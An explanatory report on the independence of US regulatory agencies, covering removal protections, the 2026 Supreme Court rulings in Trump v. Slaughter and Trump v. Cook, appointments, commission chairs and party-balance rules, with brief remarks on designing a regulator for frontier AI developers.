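# Independence of US regulatory agencies, political and industry influence over them, and lessons for overseeing frontier AI developers

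## What makes a US regulatory agency independent

A regulatory agency is a government body that makes and enforces rules for private businesses, using powers given by a legislature. US federal agencies regulate stock markets, nuclear power stations, medicines, broadcasting and much else. Some, such as the Environmental Protection Agency and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), are executive agencies, whose heads the President can dismiss at will. Others are independent regulatory agencies, which Congress placed outside the President's ordinary chain of command, usually under a commission of several members.

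For most of a century, lawyers considered a US agency independent if its statute let the President dismiss its heads only for stated reasons, such as neglect of duty. The Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) ended that protection at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair competition and the deception of consumers, and left similar protections at other agencies in doubt. Any remaining independence has to rest on other features of an agency's design. The same features are available to anyone designing a new regulator, including a regulator for frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

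### What the FTC does

Congress created the FTC in 1914, and the commission now administers about 80 statutes. It has three kinds of powers, and most large regulators have some version of each.

The FTC writes rules that carry the force of law, including rules on which documents a company must hand over before it buys another and when a website needs a parent's consent to collect a child's data. It also investigates companies and enforces the law against them, if necessary by suing in federal court, where it obtained a $2.5 billion judgment against Amazon in September 2025. Finally, it decides cases in its own internal proceedings, and its orders can bind a company, under threat of fines, before any court has reviewed the matter.

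These powers involve a great deal of discretion. The statute forbids "unfair or deceptive" practices and largely leaves the commissioners to decide what those words cover. Independence matters in practice because anyone with influence over the commissioners has some influence over which companies are sued. But the powers do not distinguish independent agencies from others. As Justice Gorsuch noted in his Supreme Court concurrence, Congress has also given sweeping authority to agencies whose heads the President could always dismiss.

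### Why Congress chose commissions

The independent agency dates from 1887, when Congress set up the Interstate Commerce Commission to regulate the railroads. It had five members, no more than three from one party, who served staggered six-year terms. The President could remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", and they could not work for a railroad or own a stake in one. *Deconstructing Independent Agencies (and Executive Agencies)* (Datla and Revesz, 2013) points out that nobody in the debates of 1887 used the word "independence", and that Congress at first housed the commission inside the Department of the Interior. Congress wanted expert and impartial decisions. It expected that long terms would let members learn the subject, and that a new body with one task would avoid the inertia of the old departments and the influence interest groups had over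 them. It also expected judges, who distrusted regulation, to defer more readily to a body that worked like a court.

By 1914, independence from the President had become a goal in itself. Justice Gorsuch's concurrence cites Robert Cushman's 1941 history of the commissions, which says that everyone who proposed a trade commission meant it to be independent. In the 1930s, influential members of Congress saw commissions as a counterweight to a strong presidency, and Congress created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the Federal Communications Commission and the National Labor Relations Board. In 1935, the Supreme Court upheld the FTC's removal clause in *Humphrey's Executor*, a case that arose because President Franklin Roosevelt had fired a commissioner over policy. The Court overruled that precedent in 2026.

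### Seven features

The commission of 1887 combined several devices that Congress has since mixed in other ways, and it has added more. Scholars usually count these:

- For-cause removal protection. The President needs a stated reason to dismiss an official. No court had ever pinned down what "inefficiency" or "neglect of duty" meant when Datla and Revesz surveyed the field, and no recent President had tested the words in litigation. The clause worked mostly by making a dismissal politically costly and open to challenge in court.
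- A multi-member commission. Several people must deliberate and vote, and the losers can publish dissents. This is slower than having one head. It is also less of a barrier than it looks, because the President usually picks the chair, and the chair usually controls the staff and the agenda.
- Fixed, staggered terms. Seats fall vacant in different years, so a new President inherits colleagues whom a predecessor chose.
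- A party-balance rule, which caps the number of members from one party. At the FTC the cap is three of five.
- Separate funding, meaning money that the agency may collect and spend without an annual vote of Congress.
- Freedom from White House review. Most agencies must clear their budgets, legislative proposals and economically significant draft rules with the President's Office of Management and Budget. Within it, the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) reviews the rules.
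- Control of the agency's own lawsuits. The Justice Department ordinarily conducts federal litigation, but some statutes let an agency go to court by itself, in certain cases only in the lower courts.

The six agencies below have different combinations of these features. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses nuclear plants, the Federal Reserve sets monetary policy and supervises banks, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) regulates consumer lending. The FDA, which is part of the Department of Health and Human Services, is the executive agency among them.

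| Agency | Leadership | Party limit | Removal clause and its standing since June 2026 | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTC | Five commissioners, staggered seven-year terms | At most three from one party | Struck down | Annual vote of Congress |
| SEC | Five commissioners, staggered five-year terms | At most three from one party | None in the statute; protection by custom only | Annual vote of Congress |
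| NRC | Five commissioners, staggered five-year terms | At most three from one party | Still in the statute, on weak legal footing | Annual vote of Congress |
| Federal Reserve | Seven governors, staggered fourteen-year terms | None | In force | Own income |
| CFPB | One director, five-year term | None | Struck down in 2020 | Drawn from the Federal Reserve |
| FDA | One commissioner, no fixed term | None | None; dismissal at will | Annual vote of Congress |

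The NRC's entry is based on the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), which says the remaining for-cause removal clauses are on "precarious" footing. The Court treated the Federal Reserve differently. On the day of the FTC ruling, it let Fed governor Lisa Cook stay in office while her lawsuit against her dismissal continues, according to Ballotpedia's *U.S. Supreme Court rules 6-3 for presidential removal of independent agency commissioners*.

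The 2026 ruling concerned only removal. The terms, the number of seats and the party caps are still law, so a President still may not appoint a fourth member of his own party to the FTC. But these rules are weaker when the President can dismiss members freely. A seven-year term becomes a maximum, and a cap of three members per party does not require anyone to fill the other two seats. President Trump could therefore dismiss both Democratic commissioners in March 2025 without breaching the cap. A 2025 executive order had already reduced independence from the White House by extending OIRA's review to many independent agencies. The FTC can still bring its own lawsuits, but the President can now dismiss at will the commissioners who decide whether to sue.

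The SEC is unusual because its statute never contained a clause limiting the President's power to remove commissioners, yet judges and Presidents acted for decades as if it did. Justice Gorsuch observed that the missing clause had generally been no bar to the SEC's independence "until today".

### No sharp line

Cases like the SEC's led Datla and Revesz to reject the division into two kinds of agency. They checked the founding statutes of 81 agencies, most of them from the federal government's official manual for 2011, for seven features. Their list adds to the one above the power to decide cases and the right to send budgets and comments straight to Congress, and it omits separate funding.

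Only 23 of the 81 agencies had an explicit removal clause. All 23 gave their heads fixed terms, but so did about half of the other 58, including agencies that nobody regards as independent, such as the National Endowment for the Arts. Four of the 23 had a single head instead of a commission. No single feature, not even a removal clause, appeared in every agency commonly called independent. The two authors conclude that agencies lie along a continuum, and that a President acting within his constitutional powers may therefore do to any agency whatever its statute does not forbid. Under this rule, courts should not infer a removal clause from fixed terms and a commission, and the White House may send any agency's draft rules to OIRA unless Congress has exempted that agency.

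Marshall Breger and Gary Edles had taken the rival view in 2000, arguing that removal protection is the critical element and that some agencies have it by implication. But only 17 of the 32 agencies they classed as independent had the clause in writing, so Datla and Revesz seem clearly right about the definition. It is less clear that the old division made little difference in practice. Datla and Revesz themselves report that Presidents were wary of dismissing commissioners even at agencies like the SEC, which had no such clause. If so, an agency's reputation for independence was enough to restrain Presidents, which a survey of statutes would not show.

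In *What Makes an Agency Independent?* (2015), the political scientist Jennifer Selin measured the degree of independence of 321 federal agencies and bureaus by coding 50 of their structural features. Independence can't be observed directly, so she used a statistical model to estimate it from which features tend to occur together, much as an examiner infers ability from answers to many questions. The model gives each agency two scores. One measures limits on whom the President can appoint to or remove from the agency's top positions, and the other measures limits on political review of the agency's decisions. On both scales, the average agency scores zero and one unit is a standard deviation.

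In the working paper behind the article, Selin's *What Makes an Agency Independent?* (2013), the features that count most toward the first score are a multi-member board, long and staggered terms, removal protection and quorum rules (a minimum number of members present for a vote). Those that count most toward the second are exemption from White House review, control of litigation and funding from outside the annual appropriations. The Federal Reserve's board scored 1.87 on the first scale and 3.82 on the second. The White House drug policy office, which is part of the President's executive office, scored 0.28 and −0.73.

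Surprisingly, agencies scored as more independent if the President picks their chair or if they have an inspector general who reports to Congress. Selin attributes this to Congress adding such controls to agencies it has otherwise freed from political control. This is plausible, and it suggests that the scores describe types of agency rather than the effect of adding any one feature. She also compared the scores with federal administrators' perceptions of political influence over their agencies, and concluded that the usual focus on commissions, terms and removal clauses can hide differences in how much power politicians have to review an agency's decisions.

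The scores are based on statutes as they stood in 2013. FTC commissioners and the CFPB director have since lost their protection from removal, and the 2025 order on White House review would lower the second score of many commissions.

### Independent of whom

Selin's two scales both measure independence from elected politicians, without separating the President from Congress. A regulator can also be too close to the industry it oversees. An agency can be independent of the President, Congress or industry without being independent of the other two.

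An agency that is more independent of the President may be less independent of Congress. The majority in the Supreme Court's ruling emphasized this, quoting an earlier opinion to say that independent agencies are insulated "from the President" but "not from politics", and often end up more subservient to Congress. It also quoted a 2001 article in which Elena Kagan, now a justice and one of the three dissenters, wrote that insulation from the President tends to increase Congress's influence. There is some empirical support for this. Datla and Revesz cite research which found that multi-member agencies respond more to congressional preferences than to presidential ones. The dissenters replied that the old FTC had never been free of the President, who named its chair and influenced its budget, and that its priorities shifted from one administration to the next.

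The CFPB has the reverse arrangement. Since 2020 the President has been able to dismiss its director at will, but its funding does not depend on an annual vote of Congress, so it can resist an appropriations committee more easily than the White House. In Selin's data, it had the highest score of any agency for freedom from political review, 4.03, slightly above the Federal Reserve.

Independence from industry depends on different rules than independence from the President. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board oversees safety at nuclear weapons sites. Its members must be respected experts with no significant financial relationship to the Energy Department or its contractors, but no clause limits the President's power to remove them. The Interstate Commerce Commission had a removal clause from the start, along with a ban on railroad jobs and holdings for its members. Even so, the political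 scientist Samuel Huntington argued in 1952 that the railroads had captured it, meaning that they had bent regulation to their own interest. By the 1960s many critics thought the commissions were as prone to capture and poor decisions as the executive agencies, and they proposed giving the President more control.

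## Whether the President may dismiss regulators

The US Constitution provides no procedure for dismissing federal officials other than impeachment by Congress. Article II gives "the executive Power" to a President and requires him to "take Care that the Laws be faithfully executed". He appoints senior officials with the Senate's consent, and Congress creates the offices they fill. For a century the Supreme Court has tried to infer from these provisions how far Congress may restrict the President's power to dismiss the people who run agencies, and its answer has changed more than once.

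Judges distinguish principal officers, such as cabinet secretaries and FTC commissioners, from inferior officers, whom principal officers supervise. The heads of regulatory agencies are principal officers, and most disputes over dismissal have been about them.

### The cases from 1926 to 2021

Under an 1876 statute, the President needed the Senate's consent to dismiss postmasters as well as to appoint them. President Wilson dismissed Frank Myers, the postmaster of Portland, Oregon, without asking the Senate, and Myers sued for back pay. In *Myers v. United States* (1926), the Supreme Court ruled against him. Chief Justice Taft, a former President, reasoned that a President cannot execute the laws alone, so he must be able to choose his subordinates and to remove "those for whom he can not continue to be responsible". Read literally, this reasoning rules out any limit on dismissals. Justices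 later disagreed about whether it covered for-cause clauses, which restrict the President's reasons for a dismissal but, unlike the 1876 statute, give the Senate no share in the decision.

The Court considered such a clause nine years later, in *Humphrey's Executor* (1935). William Humphrey, a conservative FTC commissioner two years into a seven-year term, had once called the commission "an instrument of oppression". President Roosevelt wanted someone more sympathetic to the New Deal and asked him to resign. Humphrey refused, and Roosevelt dismissed him in a one-line letter that gave no cause. Humphrey died soon afterwards, and his executor sued for the unpaid salary.

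The Court ruled unanimously for the estate. Justice Sutherland accepted that the President could dismiss "purely executive" officers at will, but he held that FTC commissioners were not in that class. He said the commission investigated and reported for Congress and recommended remedies to courts in antitrust cases. When it brought charges of unfair competition, it acted "in part quasi-legislatively and in part quasi-judicially". By this reasoning, the FTC exercised no executive power, so protecting its members from dismissal took no power from the President. Within weeks, the House of Representatives amended the bill creating the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which handles disputes between employers and unions, to give its members the same protection.

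*Morrison v. Olson* (1988) replaced this reasoning while keeping the result. Congress had created an independent counsel to investigate and prosecute alleged crimes by senior executive officials, and this prosecutor could also be removed only for cause. Prosecution is plainly executive work, so the clause could not be upheld under Sutherland's categories. The Court upheld it by seven votes to one by asking instead whether the limit on removal stopped the President from performing his constitutional duties. It also conceded in a footnote that the FTC's powers, even those of 1935, would now count as executive "at least to some degree". Lawyers have read *Morrison* in opposite ways ever since. In 2026, Justice Sotomayor's dissent read it as extending *Humphrey's Executor* to a new kind of official, while Chief Justice Roberts's majority opinion took it as evidence that nobody believed the original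 reasoning any more.

The Court stopped extending the precedent in 2010 with *Free Enterprise Fund*, a case about the board that oversees the auditors of public companies. The SEC could dismiss the board's members only for good cause, and the Court assumed that the President could dismiss SEC commissioners only for cause. The Court accepted one layer of protection but not two, so it struck out the clause protecting board members from dismissal and left the rest of the statute in place.

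In *Seila Law* (2020), the Court struck down the removal protection of the CFPB's single director. It now treated the President's power to remove officers at will as the general rule, with exceptions for expert commissions and some inferior officers. But Roberts suggested that Congress could fix the problem by turning the bureau into a commission. *Collins v. Yellen* (2021) applied the same rule to the single director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which supervises the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. The Court rejected the argument that the agency should be treated differently because its powers were narrower than the CFPB's.

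### The dismissals at the FTC

When President Trump returned to office in January 2025, the FTC had three Democratic and two Republican members. He named a new chair, Andrew Ferguson, and the outgoing chair, Lina Khan, resigned her seat, as is customary. That left two members from each party. In March, while his nominee for the empty seat was still awaiting Senate approval, Trump dismissed the two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He told them their continued service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities and cited his authority under Article II. He did not accuse them of inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Trump had first nominated Slaughter in 2018, and the Senate had confirmed her unanimously.

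Both sued, but Bedoya later resigned formally, which ended his claim. Slaughter won in the district court. The appeals court refused to suspend that order because the Supreme Court had ruled against the government on the same question in 1935. The Supreme Court then suspended the order and took the case before the appeals court had decided it. On 29 June 2026, it ruled for Trump by six votes to three.

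### The argument in *Trump v. Slaughter*

Roberts's argument has three premises:

1. The Constitution gives all executive power to one President.
2. The FTC exercises executive power.
3. Officers who exercise the President's power must be accountable to him, and they are accountable only if he can dismiss them at will.

If all three are true, the FTC's removal clause is unconstitutional. Sotomayor, joined by Justices Kagan and Jackson, answered each of them.

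Roberts cites the debates of 1787 to support the claim about a single President. Most states had weak governors who could act only with a council's consent. Some delegates to the Constitutional Convention wanted a similar council for the national government, but the Convention rejected the idea. Alexander Hamilton argued in *The Federalist* that a plural executive would conceal faults and leave the public unsure whom to blame. He described executive officers as the President's assistants or deputies. Roberts concludes that Congress would divide the executive if it could force a President to keep an assistant he wanted to dismiss.

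Sotomayor agrees that there is only one President, but denies that this settles what his power includes. Parliament had often restricted the Crown's power to dismiss even senior royal officers, and some states that vested executive power in a governor also limited his dismissals. The Convention did not discuss removal. Hamilton, the best-known advocate of a single executive, evidently thought one President could share control over dismissals, since he wrote in *Federalist* No. 77 that the Senate's consent would be necessary "to displace as well as to appoint" officers.

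The majority replied that Hamilton may have meant "replace" when he wrote "displace", and that by 1793 he was describing removal as part of the executive power. The second point is stronger than the first, because Joseph Story and James Kent, who wrote leading legal commentaries in the early nineteenth century, both took *Federalist* No. 77 to be about dismissal.

The FTC's powers are less open to dispute. The Court held in 1976 that suing to enforce the law is an executive function, and in 1983 it described agency rulemaking the same way. Roberts also counts as executive the FTC's power to issue orders against companies in its own proceedings. In his summary, an agency exercises executive power whenever it carries out a mandate from Congress against private parties.

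Sotomayor objects that the FTC of 1935 could already investigate, make rules and bring enforcement cases, so the commission the Court protected then was much like today's. She adds that if the problem was powers added later, such as seeking civil penalties, the Court could have struck those out and kept the removal clause. Roberts answers that she is defending a version of *Humphrey's Executor* "that does not exist". The 1935 ruling depended on the claim that the FTC had no executive power, and neither Sotomayor nor Slaughter's lawyers defended that claim. He seems right. Sotomayor's position is closer to *Morrison*, under which Congress may protect some officials even though they exercise executive power. The disagreement is therefore about whether accountability requires removal at will.

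Both sides rely on the First Congress, which spent days in 1789 arguing over how the President could dismiss the heads of the first departments. Some members thought the Senate had to agree, while others thought Congress could choose any arrangement. James Madison and his allies argued that removal was part of the executive power, which the legislature had "no right to diminish or modify". The draft bill made the Secretary of Foreign Affairs "removable by the President". Madison's side had those words taken out because they might look like a grant of power from Congress, and the House substituted a clause that assumed the President could dismiss the secretary. Roberts reads this as a decision that Congress has no authority over removal, and he lists Presidents from Washington to Jackson who took the same view.

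Sotomayor replies that the House was deciding whether the Senate had a say in dismissals. No version of the bill addressed whether Congress could limit the reasons for a dismissal. She cites scholars who agree that the episode left this question open, including some who broadly support the majority's theory. Roberts calls the two questions "one and the same", arguing that if the Constitution gives the President the removal power, Congress cannot restrict it, just as it cannot restrict his power to pardon. That follows from Madison's theory. But we cannot tell from the final wording how many members voted for the theory and how many only wanted to keep the Senate out.

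The early record also includes some awkward cases for the majority. The Sinking Fund Commission of 1790, which managed the national debt, had five members, including the Vice President and the Chief Justice. Roberts argues that the President could have removed both men from the commission, though not from their main offices. Sotomayor answers that there is no evidence that any President did so, and that a President could not have filled the empty seats because he could not appoint another Vice President or Chief Justice.

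The two sides also disagree about what accountability requires. Roberts argues that voters can hold a President responsible for an agency only if he can dismiss the people who run it. Sotomayor replies that Presidents could already control agencies in other ways, such as by dismissing a commissioner who neglected her duties, and that the Constitution also values stability and impartial administration. Congress and more than a dozen Presidents had balanced these aims for 140 years by creating commissions whose members could not be dismissed at will.

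The long practice did not persuade the majority, which pointed out that the Court struck down the legislative veto in 1983 even though Congress had enacted nearly 300 of them over 50 years. A legislative veto let Congress cancel an executive decision without passing a new law. As Sotomayor notes, the comparison is not very close, because legislative vetoes broke explicit constitutional rules about how Congress makes law, and no explicit rule forbids for-cause removal protection.

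The majority has a stronger argument about where Congress's power would end. Slaughter's lawyers proposed that courts uphold any reasonable restriction on removal. Roberts wrote that under that test, Congress could take over the Environmental Protection Agency, the Commerce Department and most of the Justice Department. Sotomayor answered that Congress had done nothing of the kind in the 90 years when *Humphrey's Executor* was law. Courts could also strike down a statute that kept the President from doing his own job in areas such as war or foreign affairs. That limit is vague, however, and judges would have to decide case by case how much interference is too much.

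The majority justified overruling *Humphrey's Executor* on the grounds that it was badly reasoned, inconsistent with later cases and hard to apply. Sotomayor thought reliance on the precedent was reason enough to keep it, since Congress had created dozens of agencies on the assumption that it could protect their members from dismissal. Roberts replied that Congress has no legitimate interest in keeping power that belongs to the President.

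### The powers the President gains

Justice Gorsuch joined the majority and wrote separately about the consequences. Commissions enforce statutes, judge cases, and make rules, some of which carry criminal penalties. He thinks Congress quite possibly would never have delegated so much power if it had expected the President to control it. The ruling removed the commissioners' protection from dismissal but left all these powers in place, so the President can now, in effect, use them.

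Gorsuch worries especially about the President using several agencies together. He wrote that a company the White House dislikes might survive an investigation by the Federal Communications Commission, but might not if it also faced a hostile FTC rule, a workplace safety case and a prosecution for an offence newly defined by the SEC.

Congress cannot easily take the powers back. It delegated them by simple majorities, but a President would probably veto a bill to retrieve them, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Gorsuch therefore wants the courts to enforce existing doctrines more strictly. Under these doctrines, only Congress may make laws that govern private conduct, an agency needs clear authorization for any extraordinary power, and judges and juries must decide disputes over private rights.

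Like Gorsuch, the dissenters think Congress delegated these powers because it believed the commissions would be independent, but they would have kept the removal clause. Gorsuch would instead leave regulators with less power, whoever controlled them. No other Justice joined his opinion, so for now the President has these powers without the limits Gorsuch would add.

### What the Court left open

The Court's holding concerns FTC commissioners, but its reasoning extends to everyone under the President's "general administrative control", a phrase from *Myers*. Roberts declined to define the outer bounds of executive power, and the Supreme Court reserved judgment on several kinds of institution:

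- Bodies that exercise no executive power. Roberts mentions powers "of an investigative and informative nature" that assist Congress. He also mentions organizations that have a charter from Congress but no governmental power, such as the Boy Scouts.
- Bodies whose functions have traditionally sat outside the executive branch. The Federal Reserve is his one example.
- Non-Article III courts, which Congress created outside the regular judiciary. They include the Tax Court and the Court of Federal Claims.

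Justice Thomas joined the rest of the opinion but not this part.

The majority did not discuss inferior officers or ordinary civil servants. The Court held in 1886 that Congress may protect inferior officers appointed by a department head from dismissal, and it has not overruled that decision. But Roberts relies on Madison's "chain of dependence" from the lowest officers up to the President, and that reasoning seems to cover officials below commissioners too. At the hearing, the government did not deny that its argument would also apply to inferior officers. Jones Day (2026), a law firm, concluded that the ruling "opens the door" to arguments for removing both groups. The Congressional Research Service raised the same doubt about administrative law judges, who hear cases inside agencies. If those arguments succeed, a President could pressure the officials who conduct investigations and hearings,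 as well as those who set policy.

### Lisa Cook and the Federal Reserve

The Federal Reserve Act lets the President remove a governor "for cause" but does not define "cause". In August 2025, Trump announced that he was removing Lisa Cook, one of the seven governors. Her term was due to end in 2038, according to Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Blocks President From Firing Federal Reserve Governor Lisa Cook* (2026). William Pulte, the director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency, had accused her of committing mortgage fraud before she took office. Trump cited this accusation as cause, whereas he had not claimed any cause for removing the FTC commissioners. Cook sued, and the lower courts let her stay in office while the case proceeded. They thought she was likely to show that conduct before taking office could not count as cause, and that she had not received a fair chance to respond.

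The government asked the Supreme Court to suspend that order, arguing that only the President could judge whether there was cause. The Court refused, five to four, on the same day as the FTC ruling. Roberts, again writing for the majority, held that courts may review the President's judgment (Congressional Research Service, *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors*, 2026).

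The Court did not fully define "cause". The government wanted the word to cover any concern about a governor's conduct, ability, fitness or competence, which the majority found too lenient. Cook wanted it to mean inefficiency, neglect of duty, malfeasance or ineligibility, which the majority found too strict. The majority instead required a "substantial threshold" that depends partly on how serious the alleged misconduct is and how closely it relates to a governor's duties.

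In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the Supreme Court majority ruled on procedural grounds. It applied an old rule that an officer with a fixed term must receive notice of the charges and a chance to answer them before removal. The President need not hold a trial or meet the governor, and an exchange of written arguments may be enough. The majority held that Trump's social media post gave Cook neither notice nor a chance to answer, so her removal was void. The Court did not decide whether the fraud allegations were true, or whether Trump could remove Cook for them after following the proper steps.

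The government had also argued that a court could not keep a governor in office during her lawsuit, and that any remedy, probably back pay, had to wait until the lawsuit ended. The majority rejected this because it would interfere with the Federal Reserve's independence. This part of the ruling may matter a good deal in practice. Myers and Humphrey's executor sued only for back pay. Back pay compensates the official, but the President may have controlled the agency for years by the time a court awards it.

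### Whether the exception fits the rule

Neither party in the Cook case had questioned whether the governors' protection was constitutional. Justice Thomas raised the issue in dissent, and the majority answered him so as not to "leave the public in limbo" about a major financial institution. It upheld the Federal Reserve's protection because of the history of its predecessors. Congress chartered the First Bank of the United States in 1791, with directors who answered only to private shareholders. The Second Bank followed in 1816, and the President could remove only five of its 25 directors. The majority inferred from these examples that the founders wanted to keep politics out of monetary policy. The Court had already hinted at this exception in its 2025 order in *Trump v. Wilcox*, which described the Federal Reserve as a "uniquely structured, quasi-private entity".

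The exception for the Federal Reserve is consistent with the FTC ruling if history decides these cases, since Roberts also gave great weight to the practice of the early Congresses in that ruling. It is much harder to reconcile with his argument about accountability. If everyone who exercises executive power must be removable at will, the Federal Reserve's governors should be too, because they supervise banks and the Federal Reserve can by statute secure civil penalties of up to $1 million a day.

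The historical analogy is also loose, because the First Bank's directors answered to shareholders, while the Federal Reserve's governors are public officials who regulate companies. Sotomayor, who voted for Cook, asked why only monetary policy should qualify and what would happen if Congress gave the Federal Reserve new functions. Jones Day likewise lists the extent of the Federal Reserve's protected executive power as an open question.

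Only Roberts and Justice Kavanaugh joined both majorities. The other three votes for Cook came from the dissenters in the FTC case, who think Congress may protect commissioners generally. Thomas would have either avoided the constitutional question or struck down the governors' protection. Justice Barrett saw a "serious tension" between the two rulings and thought the issue deserved "much more than a few paragraphs". Justice Alito, joined by Gorsuch, objected to settling so many new questions on an undeveloped record.

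Kavanaugh's defence was largely practical. He saw no good reason to reopen a long-settled question, and he warned that uncertainty about the Federal Reserve's independence could destabilize the economy. This is a sensible reason to want an exception, but the majority's theory of executive power does not provide for one. The Fed's protection looks fairly secure for now, since five Justices upheld it and the government did not contest it.

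### What follows for other agencies

Trump had dismissed dozens of protected officials before the ruling, and members of at least eight independent agencies had sued, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Supreme Court's interim orders had already favoured the President in most prominent cases. In *Wilcox*, it let him keep Gwynne Wilcox off the NLRB and Cathy Harris off the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears civil servants' appeals, while their lawsuits continued. The Court thought both boards probably exercised considerable executive power. By contrast, it let Shira Perlmutter, head of the Copyright Office, stay in her post during her lawsuit, though it said it was not ruling on the merits.

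Dozens of other commissions still have removal clauses in their statutes, and the safety of each clause should depend on what the agency does. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the Consumer Product Safety Commission and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission all regulate private companies, and Roberts's opinion contains no apparent basis for keeping their members' protection from dismissal. The Chemical Safety Board has a better argument, because it investigates chemical disasters and the majority treated investigative powers separately.

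Boards that mainly judge disputes are harder to classify. The majority treated the FTC's internal proceedings as executive but did not decide how to treat the Tax Court. Sotomayor asked how the NLRB and the Merit Systems Protection Board would be classified, and the majority did not answer. The *Wilcox* order suggests that the President could dismiss members of both boards at will.

Other agencies could try to follow the Federal Reserve's example. The Congressional Research Service reads the two rulings together as a sign that the Court may look for founding-era precedents when it considers other removal clauses, but few regulators can offer one. No eighteenth-century body did anything like licensing nuclear plants, and an AI regulator would have the same difficulty.

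Congress can still make a commission harder to control, and the Congressional Research Service suggests doing so through quorum rules and supermajority votes. Under a quorum rule, a President who dismissed too many members would leave the agency unable to act until the Senate confirmed replacements. A supermajority rule could give the minority party's members a veto if it required a fixed number of votes. If it required only a share of the members still in office, the President could defeat it by dismissing his opponents. Both rules can also stop an agency from acting when it should, so a President or party that wanted no regulation could use them to block it.

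## Appointments, White House review and congressional pressure

Presidents influenced commissions long before they could dismiss members at will. They chose new members and chairs, and at executive agencies they also reviewed draft rules and budgets. Congress confirms commissioners, questions them at hearings and appropriates money for most agencies. All these controls remain after *Trump v. Slaughter*, but several work differently now that a President can remove commissioners at will.

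### Filling the seats

The President nominates a commissioner, a Senate committee questions the nominee, and the full Senate votes. A senator who objects can place a hold, which forces the majority to spend scarce floor time on the nomination. Until 2013, opponents could block a nominee unless sixty senators voted to end debate. A simple majority is now enough, so the minority party has lost much of its bargaining power.

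Staggered terms limit how many seats a President can fill. The FTC has five seats with seven-year terms, so on average about 2.9 terms expire during a four-year presidency. The SEC and the NRC each have five seats with five-year terms, so four expire. The Federal Reserve has seven seats with fourteen-year terms, so only two expire.

But a President doesn't need to appoint three of the five members if he can rely on members of his own party. Under a three-member party cap, a new President's party usually already holds two seats, so he needs only one more for a majority. Feinstein and Hemel (2018), in *Partisan Balance with Bite*, point out that the cap can therefore help him. Without it, his predecessor could have filled all five seats with opponents, and he would have to wait for three vacancies.

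Devins and Lewis (2008), in *Not-So-Independent Agencies*, measured how long Presidents from Warren Harding to George W. Bush took to gain majorities on twelve commissions. On average, Presidents took nine or ten months to get a majority from their own party, and 26 months to appoint a majority of commissioners themselves. A party majority took one or two months if the previous President came from the same party, and 13 or 14 months if he did not. Bill Clinton and George W. Bush, who each took over from the other party, needed about 20 months on average.

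The delay depends partly on which seats fall vacant. Outgoing Presidents tend to give the terms that last longest to their own partisans, who tend to stay. After a change of party in the White House, opposition commissioners left about four and a half months before their terms ended, while members of the new President's party left eleven months early. The Senate had also become slower to confirm nominees since the mid-1970s.

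Senators used the delays to bargain, holding up the President's own choice until he also nominated someone their party wanted for an opposition seat. The Senate would then confirm the two together. Devins and Lewis cite a 2007 working paper by the legal scholar Daniel Ho, which found that the share of nominees confirmed within two days of each other rose from 24% before 1980 to 48% afterwards. This bargain is worth much less if the President can dismiss the opposition's nominee soon after confirmation.

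### The chair

At many commissions, the President can also choose a new chair from among the sitting members on his first day, without a Senate vote. Phillips, a legal scholar, surveyed all federal executive-branch commissions and found that most have what he calls a strong chair, who runs the agency day to day. The other members have statutory power to restrict the chair at fewer than one in five commissions. According to Phillips (2024), in *The Inadvertent Creation of Strong-Chair Commissions*, Congress gave chairs these powers to make administration more efficient, not to make them the main policymakers. Chairs took on that role later, as agencies began to make policy mostly by writing rules, which requires a large staff.

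A chair can sometimes avoid a vote by delegating a decision to staff. Nathan Simington, then a Republican member of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), complained to a House committee in 2023 that such delegation kept matters from the full commission, as Next TV's *Simington* reported. A Democrat chaired the FCC at the time, but the complaint would apply equally to a Republican chair.

Feinstein and Zaring (2024) studied 684 current and former commissioners at eleven commissions and found that members other than the chair have become more likely to leave. They suspect one reason is that chairs have become more dominant. This complicates the earlier finding that opposition members stay to the end of their terms. A seat gives an opponent of the President a vote and a platform, but the job is less attractive if the chair controls the agenda and the staff.

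### Whether party balance changes decisions

Party-balance rules go back at least to 1882, when Congress set up a commission to keep polygamists from voting or standing for office in Utah. These rules cap the number of seats one party can hold but don't reserve the rest for its main rival, so a Republican President could legally appoint three Republicans and two independents. But Feinstein and Hemel found that only seven of 216 appointments to seats closed to the President's party between 1979 and 2014 went to independents.

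A President could also look for a friendly member of the other party. Richard Nixon, for example, appointed James Quello to the FCC. Quello was a Democrat who had donated $1,100 to Nixon's re-election campaign. A 1976 report for the Senate Commerce Committee expressed doubt that Presidents of either party had chosen "bona fide, honest-to-God" members of the other.

Feinstein and Hemel tested this by estimating the political views of 578 appointees to 23 agencies from their campaign donations. Someone who gives mainly to conservative candidates gets a conservative score, whatever party they belong to. The rules had at most a modest effect from the late 1970s to the early 1990s, when Presidents could still find many conservative Democrats and liberal Republicans. The effect was much stronger from the mid-1990s. Clinton and Barack Obama tended to appoint quite conservative Republicans, and George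 W. Bush tended to appoint quite liberal Democrats.

The Senate may have forced Presidents to appoint real opponents from the other party, or Presidents may have run out of sympathetic candidates in that party. If Senate pressure were the main cause, the gap between Presidents and their cross-party appointees should have widened when the opposition controlled the Senate. It did not, which favours the second explanation.

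Donations show members' views but not what the agency decides. Ho found that an FCC commissioner's party strongly predicted their votes, even after he accounted for the appointing President's party. Brown and Candeub's *Partisans & Partisan Commissions* (2010) examined 28 years of FCC orders and found that most were unanimous and that party mattered less than expected. Both findings can hold because commissions decide many routine matters, and party differences appear mainly in the contested ones. Party-line voting has also grown. Technology Policy Institute's *The Partisan FCC* reports that it was more common under Tom Wheeler, Obama's second FCC chair, than under the average chair of either party since 1994.

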